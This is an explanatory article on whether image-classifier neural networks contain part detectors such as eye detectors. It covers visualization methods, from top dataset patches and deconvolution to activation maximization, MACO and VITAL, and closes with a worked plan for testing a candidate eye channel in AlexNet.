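# Part detectors in image classifiers: whether networks build objects from parts such as eyes, and how visualization finds the neurons responsible

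## What a part detector is and why eyes are the usual example

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each label in a fixed list, such as "tabby cat", "school bus" or "goldfinch". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, which learn the task from a large collection of labelled photographs. Each label names the whole image, and nobody marks where the cat's eyes are or tells the network that cats have eyes. Yet researchers who examine trained networks report units that respond to eyes, wheels, heads and other object parts. They call such a unit a part detector, meaning a neuron or combination of neurons that responds when one object part is present and seldom otherwise.

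If part detectors exist, they suggest that a classifier finds an object's parts first and then recognizes the object from them. A person might explain in the same way why a few pencil strokes make a face. This explanation is attractive because people can follow it, but it could be false, or true of only some parts in some networks.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Most of this research concerns convolutional neural networks, which pass the grid through a series of layers. Each layer computes new grids from those of the previous layer. *How convolutional neural networks see the world* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard steps.

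The basic element is a filter, a small block of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over one small region of its input, multiplies each input value by the weight that covers it, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. If the total is negative, the output is zero. This cut-off goes by the name of rectification, or ReLU. One neuron therefore computes

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

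where the x's are the input values in the region, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. The output is large where high input values meet positive weights and low ones meet negative weights, so a filter works as a pattern-matcher. One with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a high value wherever a light area borders a dark area to its right.

The network applies the same filter at every position of the image. The results form an activation map, a grid that records how well the filter's pattern matched at each position. The filter and its map make up a channel, and each number in the map is one neuron. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes the fifth layer of a widely studied network called AlexNet, which has 256 channels, each with a 13 by 13 map. The layer therefore has 43,264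 neurons but only 256 learned patterns. A filter in a later layer generally covers many or all of the earlier layer's maps, so its weights determine which earlier patterns raise its output and in what relative positions.

The network shrinks the maps between some layers by pooling. Max-pooling, the common form, keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. A pattern can then shift by a pixel with little effect on later layers, but the network loses some information about where the pattern was.

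Filters and pooling enlarge the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a given neuron. For example, a network might apply a 3-by-3 filter, then 2-by-2 pooling, then another 3-by-3 filter. A neuron after the first filter depends on 3 by 3 pixels, a pooled value on 4 by 4, and a neuron after the second filter on 8 by 8. After several more layers the receptive field may cover a whole head, so researchers look for eye detectors in the middle and later layers.

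AlexNet's last layers are fully connected, meaning each neuron has a separate weight for every value in the layer below. The final layer gives one score per class. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "bus" become about 84, 11 and 4 percent.

Training starts with random weights. The training program runs a photograph through the network, compares the output with the correct label and measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss. It then uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating these steps over a large training set produces all the filters. If an eye detector forms, it forms because responding to eyes helps the network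 name animals correctly.

Yosinski and colleagues found a channel that responds to faces in the fifth layer of a close copy of AlexNet. The network was trained on ImageNet, which has no "face" class among its 1,000 classes, although many of its photographs contain faces. The channel responded to the faces of people and animals, and kept responding as the researchers changed scale, pose and lighting in front of a webcam. They think it detects faces because faces provide useful partial information for a later decision about the class.

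Four designs recur in research on part detectors. AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Qin and colleagues count about 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters in it. VGG-16 (2014) is deeper, with sixteen layers of weights, and all its convolutional filters are 3-by-3. InceptionV1 (2014), which its makers at Google also called GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their maps. Vision transformers (from 2020) cut the image into square patches and, in every layer, combine information from all of them, so even an early neuron can depend on the entire image.

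### Four claims about parts

The statement "The network recognizes a dog from its eyes, nose and ears" contains at least four claims that need different evidence.

- The network encodes the part somewhere. A simple calculation on the activations of some layer can recover whether the image contains an eye.
- A single neuron encodes the part. Its activation alone is a good guide to whether there is an eye in the right place.
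- Later neurons use the part to compute the whole. The score for "dog" depends on the network's response to the eye.
- The spatial arrangement of the parts matters. Two eyes above a nose raise the response to a head, and the same pieces shuffled do not.

The claim about encoding has to specify a "simple" calculation because the pixels already contain the eye, so the claim would be trivial if any sufficiently powerful calculation counted. Even with that restriction, a network can encode eyes without having an eye neuron. The information might be spread over thirty channels, none of them reliable alone. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features, are one tool for finding such combinations. Yosinski and colleagues saw channels that seemed to match natural parts such as wheels and faces, but left open whether representations in general are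 local to one channel or distributed over several.

A single neuron should have to meet a strict standard to count as a part detector. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, count a filter as a good part detector if it finds most instances of the part and produces few false alarms. Nine pictures of eyes can show that a neuron responds to eyes, but not how many eyes it misses or what else excites it. The paper defines a semantic part as a region that people can interpret, such as a leg or a wheel, and considers whether some filters instead respond to patches that recur in a class and help to identify it. A filter for "dark disc surrounded by brown fur" would fire on many dogs' eyes, but also on other things.

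A neuron that detects eyes well may still have little effect on the rest of the network, because the next layer might give it weights close to zero. To find out whether later neurons use it, researchers can inspect those weights, or set the neuron's activation to zero and see which class scores change, which is called ablation.

A neuron's weights can make its response depend on how parts are arranged. For example, an imaginary head neuron might have a filter with positive weights for the eye channel at the upper left and upper right, and for the nose channel lower down in the middle. It would then respond most to a face with its features in the usual places. Computing a larger feature from a particular spatial arrangement of smaller ones in earlier layers is called hierarchical composition. If the filter instead had equal weights for the eye channel at every position, and likewise for the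 nose channel, the neuron would still use the parts, but it would respond about as strongly to a scrambled face as to an intact one.

Sensitivity to arrangement does not prove that a network detects parts either. A neuron that matched a face as one large template would also respond less to a scrambled face, even if the network had no eye detector.

### One eye detector or many

Dogs, birds and people all have eyes, and a classifier might detect those eyes in two ways. A global part detector responds to a part in every class that has it, so one eye detector would work for all three. A class-specific part detector responds to the part in only one class or a few similar ones, so a detector for dog eyes would not respond to bird eyes.

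A global eye detector should respond across animals that otherwise look very different, and later neurons for many kinds of head should give it positive weight. If the network uses it, removing it should lower the scores of many animal classes together. Removing a dog-eye detector should mainly lower the scores of dog classes and barely affect those of birds. Tests must include more than one kind of animal to distinguish the two, because they can behave identically on dog photographs.

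AlexNet's last convolutional layer has too few channels to have a separate eye channel for each class with eyes. It has 256 channels, and nearly 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are animals, most of them with eyes. Any class-specific detectors in that layer would have to serve groups of similar classes or consist of combinations of channels. A network could also have both global and class-specific detectors, perhaps with the global ones in earlier layers and the more specific ones later.

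Yosinski and colleagues found something like both kinds of face detector in the fifth layer of the network they examined. Channel 111 responded strongly to a cat's face, and the nine training images that activated it most all showed cats. Channel 151 responded to human, cat and lion faces, but its top nine images all showed human faces. Someone who looked only at those images would have taken it for a human-face detector, and its wider response became clear only through further tests.

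Eyes are a good example because many classes share them, while the surrounding fur, feathers, scales or skin varies. People can also spot them easily in images made by activation maximization, a technique that changes an image step by step to increase a chosen neuron's activation. Yosinski and colleagues list eyes among the recognizable features in such images. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) presents a neuron in GoogLeNet that "seems to detect lizard eyes". That label describes what the picture resembles. It would take tests on other animals to establish whether the neuron also responds to, say, a parrot's eyes.

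Eyes are a familiar and easily recognized example, but also a difficult one. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues point out that receptive fields in the higher layers are much larger than a small part such as an eye. Eyes also rarely appear without a head around them, so a neuron that fires at an eye may be responding to the brow, the muzzle or the whole face. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compared filters with hand-drawn boxes around parts, the filters generally detected parts that were large or very distinctive of their object, such as torsos, heads and wheels.

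### Where the expectation came from

The idea that recognition proceeds from small features to large ones predates image classifiers and came from the study of animal brains. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats and distinguished two types, simple and complex. According to *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, most simple cells respond strongly to edges or gratings at a preferred orientation and depend on exactly where the light and dark bands fall. Complex cells also prefer an orientation but tolerate changes in the position of the bands. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* reports that Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell gets its preference by combining inputs from several cells whose receptive fields lie along a line. In this account, the simple cell detects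 an edge by combining responses to spots.

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) turned the scheme into a working network for recognizing shapes. He knew the biological hierarchy did not hold in its original form, since some complex cells, for instance, receive direct connections from the relay station that precedes the cortex. He kept it as a description of the main flow of information and added higher stages, encouraged by reports of cells in monkeys that responded to things as specific as the silhouette of a monkey's hand. The neocognitron alternates layers of "S-cells", which detect features, with layers of "C-cells", which respond if any of several neighbouring S-cells does. Each group of S-cells shares one set of weights across all positions, so it closely resembles a filter, and the C-cells closely resemble pooling.

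Fukushima's illustration with the letter "A" shows what hierarchical composition would look like if all four claims about parts held at once. Early cells detect the peak of the letter and the two junctions where the crossbar meets the legs. A cell in the next stage responds only if these three features appear in the right configuration, and it stops responding when their relative positions change too much. Inhibition also prevents a response if irrelevant features are present, such as the ends of lines in the wrong places.

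Fukushima also argued that a network would not need vastly more feature detectors to recognize more patterns. He reasoned that with more patterns, several are more likely to contain the same feature, so one group of cells, especially near the input, can serve many patterns. His simulations were too small to test this thoroughly. With 24 groups of cells in each layer, the network learned five digits, but it learned all ten only with careful adjustment of its settings, which he took as a sign that 24 groups were too few.

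In computer vision, part-based models represent an object as a set of parts with a permitted layout. According to Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, parts are useful because they vary less in appearance than whole objects, they cope better with changes of pose, and their configuration carries information about the object's aspect. The designer of such a model decides in advance that it will use parts, but a convolutional classifier is given no such instruction. In his slides *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) grouped the neocognitron with convolutional networks as stacks of simple-cell and complex-cell layers, and distinguished them by their training, which is unsupervised for the neocognitron and fully supervised for convolutional networks.

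The result that did most to make learned parts seem plausible before 2012 came from an unsupervised network. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) trained a three-layer network without labels, one layer at a time, with each layer learning to model the activity of the layer below. The first layer learned edges from photographs of natural scenes. They trained the upper two layers on up to 100 images from a single category, such as faces, cars, elephants or chairs. The second layer learned features that corresponded to object parts, and the third combined these into larger features. Lee and colleagues described the parts only as "object parts" and did not name the eyes visible in the published pictures.

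They measured how well individual features distinguished faces from motorbikes and cars, using a score where 1 is perfect. For the network trained on faces, the average score rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. Part of that rise is unsurprising, since the upper layers were trained only on faces. In a more informative experiment, they trained the upper layers on a mix of cars, faces, motorbikes and airplanes. The second layer then learned some parts specific to one category and some shared by several, while the third layer's features were more specific to whole objects.

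These findings do not automatically apply to classifiers. A network trained to model its input benefits from representing whatever recurs in the images, such as eyes in a set of face photographs, whereas a classifier benefits only from representing what helps separate the classes. Yosinski and colleagues mention a common worry that a classifier might identify jaguars by the spots on their fur and ignore their four legs. Their own images, which came from classifiers rather than the deep belief network, led them to suspect that classifiers retain more of an object's structure than this.

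## How visualization finds a candidate eye detector

AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 1,376 channels, and training does not label them by what they detect. To find one that responds to eyes, a researcher has to work out which images excite each channel. Yosinski and colleagues divide the methods for doing this into dataset-centric ones, which run real images through the network, and network-centric ones, which construct an image using only the network. The two kinds have different weaknesses, so a careful researcher uses both.

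### Real images that excite a channel

The simplest method is to collect dataset examples, the real images or patches that activate a channel most strongly. The slides for Georgia Tech's deep learning course, *CS 4803 / 7643*, describe the first steps, which are to pick a layer and a channel, run many images through the network, and record the channel's values. The researcher then sorts the values, finds where in the channel's map each of the highest occurred, and crops the image to the receptive field of the neuron at that position. Researchers often show the top nine patches.

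If all nine patches contain a dog's eye, the channel becomes a candidate eye detector. But the patches also contain eyelids, fur and probably part of a muzzle. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) that it is hard to see which part of an input causes a high activation. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. The photograph alone does not show whether the grass matters.

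Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, dealt with this by tracing an activation back to the pixels. Their tool, the deconvolutional network, runs the classifier's operations in reverse. It needs no training of its own because it reuses the classifier's filters. For one activation, the procedure is:

1. Run the photograph through the classifier. At each max-pooling step, record which position held the largest value.
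2. Choose an activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its recorded position.
4. Set negative values to zero.
5. Apply the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the inputs below according to the weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels.

The result looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that the calculation is almost the same as using backpropagation to find how the activation depends on each pixel. The two methods differ only at the rectification steps, where backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the value was negative in the forward pass, while the deconvolutional network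 blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative.

Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to a modified AlexNet. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to more class-specific things such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects in varying poses. For one layer-4 channel, the traced images exaggerated the eyes and noses of dogs. The top patches for one layer-5 channel seemed to have little in common, but the traced images highlighted the grass in the background.

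To check the traced images, they slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the channel's activation at each position. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region highlighted in the traced image. The experiment also showed that a channel can respond strongly to something that matters little to the classification. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the most active layer-5 channel responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the class probability the most.

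### Building an image by gradient ascent

Erhan and colleagues replaced the search through photographs with a search through all possible images, and called it activation maximization. If a(x) is the activation that image x produces, they look for

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ measures the overall size of the pixel values and ρ is a fixed limit. Without a limit, the search could keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast.

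The search starts from random noise. Backpropagation gives ∂a/∂x, the rate at which the activation changes with each pixel value. The program moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, rescales the image to the permitted size and repeats until the activation barely rises. The weights, which training changes using the same calculation, stay fixed throughout.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained without labels on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. They started from nine different noise images for each unit and, to their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested each unit's pattern on the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the unit they came from. In larger networks, several quite different images can strongly activate the same neuron.

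Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet classifiers. They maximized a class score minus a penalty on large pixel values, S(x) − λ‖x‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used the score before softmax because a search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. If the scores for "dog", "cat" and "bus" are 3, 1 and 0, lowering the "cat" score to −5 raises the probability of "dog" from about 84 to 95 percent without making the image more like a dog.

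A search for part detectors optimizes an image to maximize activations inside the network. Google Research lists the main choices of which activations to maximize. One is a single neuron, meaning one channel at one position, which confines the pattern to that neuron's receptive field. Another is an entire channel. Every position then adds to the total, so the search tends to fill the image with copies of the pattern. An image full of eyes therefore does not mean that the channel responds to groups of eyes. A third objective, DeepDream, sums the squares of all the activations in a layer, which exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to.

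### Why plain ascent produces noise

Gradient ascent without further constraints produces images that few people would recognize. Yosinski and colleagues describe extreme pixel values, fine regular patterns and copies of common motifs that do not form a whole. This happens partly because their input image contains 154,587 numbers (227 by 227 pixels in three colours). For small changes, a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, so shifting every number by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about ε times the sum of the sizes of all the gradients. That rise can be large even if nobody can see the change in the image. Adversarial examples, slightly altered photographs that a network misclassifies, work in the same way.

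Yosinski and colleagues tentatively explain why the noise consists mainly of high frequencies, meaning patterns that alternate over a few pixels. In the first layer, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, about 17 times the average of 5.4 for the five finest. A layer-2 neuron that uses both kinds about equally would need weights about 17 times larger for the fine filters. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so it sends a much stronger signal to the fine filters, and the image changes mostly in its fine detail.

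Google Research suggests that the high frequencies may come from pooling and from filters that skip positions. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time (a stride of 4). Away from the borders, each pixel therefore lies under two or three filter positions in each direction. This makes the gradient uneven in a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, and the search copies that pattern into the image. Google Research also says that nobody fully understands the cause, and the two explanations could both be right.

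### Four ways to restrain the search

Yosinski and colleagues add a correction after every step of the ascent:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here η is the step size and r is a regularizer, an operation that makes the image slightly more like a natural one. If r does nothing, this is plain ascent. The network's input has the average training image subtracted from it, so a pixel value of zero means the average colour at that position and not black. They tested four regularizers:

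- Decay multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, r(x) = (1 − θ)x. It prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image.
- Blur smooths the image with a small Gaussian filter, which suppresses fine patterns. Blurring every few steps saves time and has a similar effect to blurring more gently at each step.
- Clipping pixels of small norm works on the strength of each pixel, √(R² + G² + B²), and sets those below a chosen percentile to zero. Without it, every pixel drifts towards some pattern that helps a little, even far from the main object.
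- Clipping pixels of small contribution removes the pixels that matter least to the activation. An exact measurement would need one run of the network per pixel, more than 51,000 in all. They approximate it by multiplying each colour value by its gradient, adding the three products and ignoring the sign.

Each regularizer helped on its own, but combinations worked better. A search of 300 random combinations of settings yielded four that complemented each other. The best single combination used very weak decay (θ = 0.0001) and a blur of width 1 on every fourth step. It used no clipping, so most of the improvement seems to come from suppressing fine detail. Another of the four set half of the pixels to zero, leaving only a sparse set of important regions.

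With these settings, the optimized images showed recognizable eyes, wheels, shoulders and bottles. Yosinski and colleagues could guess an output neuron's class from a set of its images in nearly every case, though this is their own judgement and not a controlled test. They hand-picked the images they printed to illustrate the layers, but they also published images for every channel, so a reader can check how typical the printed ones are.

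### What live testing added

Yosinski and colleagues built a program that shows all of a layer's activations at once while a photograph or webcam video runs through the network. When the user selects a channel, the program also shows images optimized to excite it, the nine training patches that excite it most, and the deconvolutional traces of those patches. The user can hold up an object, cover part of it or move it, and watch how the channel responds. Yosinski and colleagues used this method to learn that channel 151 of layer 5 responds to animal faces as well as human ones.

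Channel 2 of the same layer responds to both dog faces and flowers. The researchers saw the response to flowers when they showed the network a scene that included a flowered blanket. Most people would call the channel a dog-face detector based on its top nine patches, which all show dog faces. The optimized images contain traces of flowers, but the top nine patches and their deconvolutional traces do not.

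The way the patches are selected is enough to explain this. If dog faces usually give an activation between 50 and 60, and flowers between 30 and 40, no flower will reach the top nine, even if thousands of them excite the channel. A researcher can reduce the problem by also sampling lower-ranked patches, which Google Research counts as an advantage of real images over optimized ones. In a search for eye detectors, the researcher would also check what excites a channel to half its maximum.

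The program also showed that activations in the last three layers varied with small changes in the input, often just webcam noise. Layer 5 was steadier. Some of its channels kept responding to faces, shoulders or text, though others matched no natural part.

### Several images for one neuron

A single optimized image can leave out other things that excite a neuron. To show these too, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, start the ascent from several images. For a channel in a middle layer, they take the 1,000 images or patches, out of 50,000, that excite it most. They describe each by the values of all the layer's channels at the relevant position, reduce these descriptions to two dimensions and group similar images or patches into clusters. For each cluster, they average the 15 images nearest the centre and start the ascent from that blurry average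 instead of from noise.

Starting from different images made no noticeable difference in layers 1 and 2. From layer 3 upwards the results differed, at first in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers in the number and type of objects. The method's weaknesses are that the researcher has to choose the number of clusters and that the ascent may reach the same result whatever the starting image. For one neuron in a fully connected layer, starting images of a photocopier and a truck both turned into something like a yellow dog.

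Google Research gets variety more directly, by optimizing several images together and penalizing similarity between them. It measures similarity by calculating how strongly each pair of channels responds together in each image, then comparing the results across images. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, similarly search for a batch of images that all excite a unit strongly while being as distinct from one another as possible.

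In one of Google Research's examples, optimizing an image to activate unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet produced two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When the optimization also rewarded variety, some of the images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The unit seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Someone relying on the single image might well have listed unit 143 as an eye detector.

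Varied images can also cause false alarms, because the pressure to differ can introduce unrelated details. Google Research gives eyes as an example. Other units respond to things with no obvious connection, such as unit 55 in a later layer, which produced cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and more images will not make it a clean part detector.

### Making the images more natural

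Stronger constraints make optimized images easier to recognize, but they also make it harder to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the constraint. Google Research arranges the methods on a scale from unconstrained ascent to real photographs.

A fairly weak constraint is to shift, rotate and resize the image slightly at random before each step. A picture of an eye still excites an eye detector after moving by a few pixels, but a fine pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel does not. Google Research's settings include shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5 percent.

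Google Research also has the search adjust the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and these coefficients give the strength and position of each wave. The method first scales them so that all frequencies have equal energy and removes the usual correlations between colours. The objective stays the same, but the steps no longer favour high frequencies so heavily. Most images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 such steps combined with the random movements.

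Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a much stronger constraint, a generator network that had learned to produce realistic images. It takes a code of 4,096 numbers, in the format of the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, and turns it into an image. The search changes the code y:

y* = arg max [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

G(y) is the generated image and λ is 0.005. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. The search also keeps each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. It can therefore reach only images that the generator can produce.

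The results look far more realistic than earlier ones, but the realism might come from the generator. To test this, the researchers trained classifiers on some classes of altered photographs, such as photographs cut into quarters and shuffled. The generated images for those classes were altered too, so they do depend on the neuron. The method produces good pictures of lamps and birds, but the researchers acknowledge that it is poor at visualizing the faces of people and animals for neurons inside the network, which makes it a bad choice for finding eye detectors.

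### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Many recent methods still use gradient ascent, but with a better constraint. A common one is MACO (magnitude-constrained optimization). It fixes the strength of every wave in the image at the level of a typical natural image and changes only the phases, which determine where the crests fall. The search can then rearrange high-frequency energy but cannot add more. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture groups of neurons that contribute to a prediction, by maximizing the sum of their activations.

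*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real image patches instead of maximizing the target neuron's activation. The method cuts training images into patches, selects those that excite the neuron most, and records how the activations of each channel in several earlier layers are distributed over these patches. It then adjusts a new image until the activations it produces have similar distributions. If a channel is highly active at 5 percent of positions in the real patches, an image covered in copies of the motif that activates it will not match.

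Matching alone would also reproduce irrelevant features that often appear with the part. For example, many of the image patches that most strongly activate a neuron for birds' beaks may contain grass. VITAL therefore weights each earlier-layer activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target neuron, which removes most of the grass from the visualization. Fur and muzzles cause the same problem for an eye neuron, so this weighting is the most useful part of the method for finding one.

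Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL's images were easier to understand than those of MACO and two other methods, on several measures and in a study with human viewers. All the methods, including VITAL, had trouble with complex spatial arrangements. VITAL is also limited by its reference patches. If it took them from the top patches of AlexNet's channel 2, which show only dog faces, the flowers would probably not appear in its images.

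*DEXTER* (2025) instead adjusts a text prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion until the resulting picture excites the chosen neurons, which can be output neurons or ones in intermediate layers. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that going through a prompt loses information, and that the loss is worse for neurons inside a network, where it can make the method useless. It proposes EnergyDPS to avoid this loss. The objection is plausible for eyes, because a prompt can easily ask for a dog's eye but not for a dark disc of a certain size with short brown hair on its left. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends gradient ascent from classifiers to features inside image generators.

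Visualization methods need some changes for vision transformers. Gradient ascent still works, because it requires only a gradient from the unit back to the pixels. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one version to intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and transformers. But a transformer's units have no small receptive field to cut out for dataset examples. VITAL's selection step instead crops many patches from the training images, enlarges each to full size, runs it through the network and ranks it by the unit's average activation over all positions. Older constraints also work less well on transformers. When Görgün and colleagues visualized the classes of a large transformer, MACO and the Fourier method produced repetitive patterns that were hard to interpret.

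### A search worked through

Suppose a researcher wants to find an eye detector in AlexNet. The receptive fields narrow down the layers. If neighbouring neurons in the layer below are d pixels apart in the photograph, a filter or pooling step of width k enlarges the receptive field by (k − 1) × d. A stride of s then multiplies the spacing d by s. Starting from a single pixel, where the receptive field and the spacing are both 1, the sums are:

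| Step | Width k | Stride s | Receptive field (pixels) | New spacing d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 | 4 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 | 8 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 1 | 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 | 8 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 | 16 |
| Layer 3 | 3 | 1 | 67 + 2 × 16 = 99 | 16 |
| Layer 4 | 3 | 1 | 99 + 2 × 16 = 131 | 16 |
| Layer 5 | 3 | 1 | 131 + 2 × 16 = 163 | 16 |

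In a close-up where a dog's head is 160 pixels wide, an eye with its lids might measure 30 pixels. The receptive field of a layer-1 neuron covers only part of the eye. A layer-2 field covers all of it, but Zeiler and Fergus found that neurons in that layer respond mainly to corners and simple colour patterns. A layer-3 field covers the eye and its surroundings, a layer-4 field most of the head, and a layer-5 field the whole head. Layers 3 and 4 are the best places to start, with layer 5 as a comparison. A neuron with a large receptive field can still be an eye detector, since its weights may give the outer region little influence, but more features in the field could explain its response. Photographs of whole animals are of little use because the eye may be only 5 pixels wide.

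Layers 3 and 4 have 384 channels each, or 768 in all. For every channel, the researcher collects the top nine patches, a sample from lower in the ranking and a few optimized images from different random starts. Görgün and colleagues report 23 to 28 seconds per image for MACO and 2 to 3 minutes for VITAL on neurons inside a network. One image for each of the 768 channels would therefore take 5 to 6 hours with MACO and 26 to 38 hours with VITAL, so it makes sense to use a faster method first and save VITAL for the most promising channels.

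A channel goes on the shortlist if eyes appear in both its real patches and its optimized images. If eyes appear only in the real patches, the channel may be responding to fur or a muzzle that appears with them. If they appear only in the optimized images, they may be an artifact. Researchers have tested separately how misleading optimized images can be. For each channel on the list, the researcher also records what else could explain the pictures, such as dark circles, whole faces or fur.

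New images can then separate these explanations. The table shows the response to expect from an ideal detector of each kind.

| Test image | Eye detector | Dark-circle detector | Face detector | Fur detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact animal face | High | High | High | High |
| Eye alone on a plain background | High | High | Low | Low |
| Dark button on cloth | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Plain dark circle | Low | High | Low | Low |
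| Face with the eyes masked | Low | Low | Fairly high | High |

In the test images, the buttons and circles should be about as large as the eyes, and the eyes should come from several kinds of animal, including some without fur. A black mask over an eye would look like a dark circle, so the mask should match the surrounding fur or skin. Any mask also adds edges and hides part of the face, so the researcher needs a second set of faces with an equally large mask on the cheek for comparison. For each image, the researcher records the highest value in the channel's map and its position, because a high value at the nose is not evidence of an eye detector.

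Suppose a layer-4 channel has an average activation of 40 on intact faces, 36 on eyes alone, 8 on faces with masked eyes and 38 on faces with a masked cheek. It also averages 33 on buttons and 30 on plain circles. The channel responds to dark circles, and it resembles an excellent eye detector in the first four tests because dark circles in photographs of animals are usually eyes. If it had averaged 9 on buttons and 6 on circles, it would have been a strong candidate. The researcher would still have to test it on ordinary annotated photographs, where single channels have done poorly at detecting eyes.

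## The view that networks build wholes from detected parts

Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying the channels of one classifier, InceptionV1, and the weights between them. In their account, early layers detect edges and curves, and later layers use these to detect eyes, heads and cars. This structure resembles that of Fukushima's neocognitron.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a neural network and that people can understand them. A feature may be a single neuron or a weighted combination of several, called a direction. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper describes a whole being built from parts: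 "You can see a dog head be assembled from eyes, snout, fur and tongue."

The team knew that this was controversial. Some researchers thought it almost trivially true that meaningful neurons exist. Others thought that classifiers respond mainly to texture, and that people had misread the neurons that seemed to stand for objects or parts. The team responded by examining a few cases in great detail. It uses "neuron" for a whole channel, so "4b:409" means channel 409 of the layer mixed4b.

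### From edges to small heads

The team sorted the 1,056 channels in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families of similar features. The receptive fields in the table are calculated the same way as those for AlexNet, using the widest filter in each layer.

| Layer | Channels | Receptive field (pixels) | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 | Edges at one orientation, contrasts between colours |
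| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 | Edges with either side dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 | Lines, corners, tiny curves, one tiny circle |
| mixed3a | 256 | 59 | Curves, triangles, small circles and eyes |
| mixed3b | 480 | 91 | Larger curves, object boundaries, parted fur, eyes, crude small heads |

Each step has a fairly simple explanation. For example, one conv2d0 filter responds to an edge that is dark on the left, and another responds to the same edge when it is dark on the right. A conv2d1 channel with positive weights for both filters responds in either case, much like a complex cell in the visual cortex. In conv2d2, filters 3 positions wide combine short edges at slightly different angles to detect tiny curves. Channels in mixed3a then combine those curves with the output of the tiny circle detector to detect small circles and eyes.

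An eye 30 pixels wide is too big for a receptive field in conv2d2 but fits easily into one in mixed3a, where the team reports the first eye detectors. Part of the evidence for these detectors is their weights, which show how they combine curves and circles. The weights are good evidence that a channel detects circles but weaker evidence that it detects eyes, because a channel that combines curves into a ring might respond equally well to a button. The team lists small circles and eyes as one family.

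In mixed3b, the team reports more eye detectors and the first crude detectors for very small heads. It identified many of the layer's channels by looking at the real images that activate them. An automatic comparison with labelled photographs instead weakly matched many of these channels, including an apparent eye detector, to other things, often whole objects that seem too complex for such an early layer. The team trusted its own reading, and the automatic labels do look implausible, but a detector that also responds to other things would match every label weakly too. The team says some mixed3b channels seem to be on the way to detecting animal body parts but still respond to much else.

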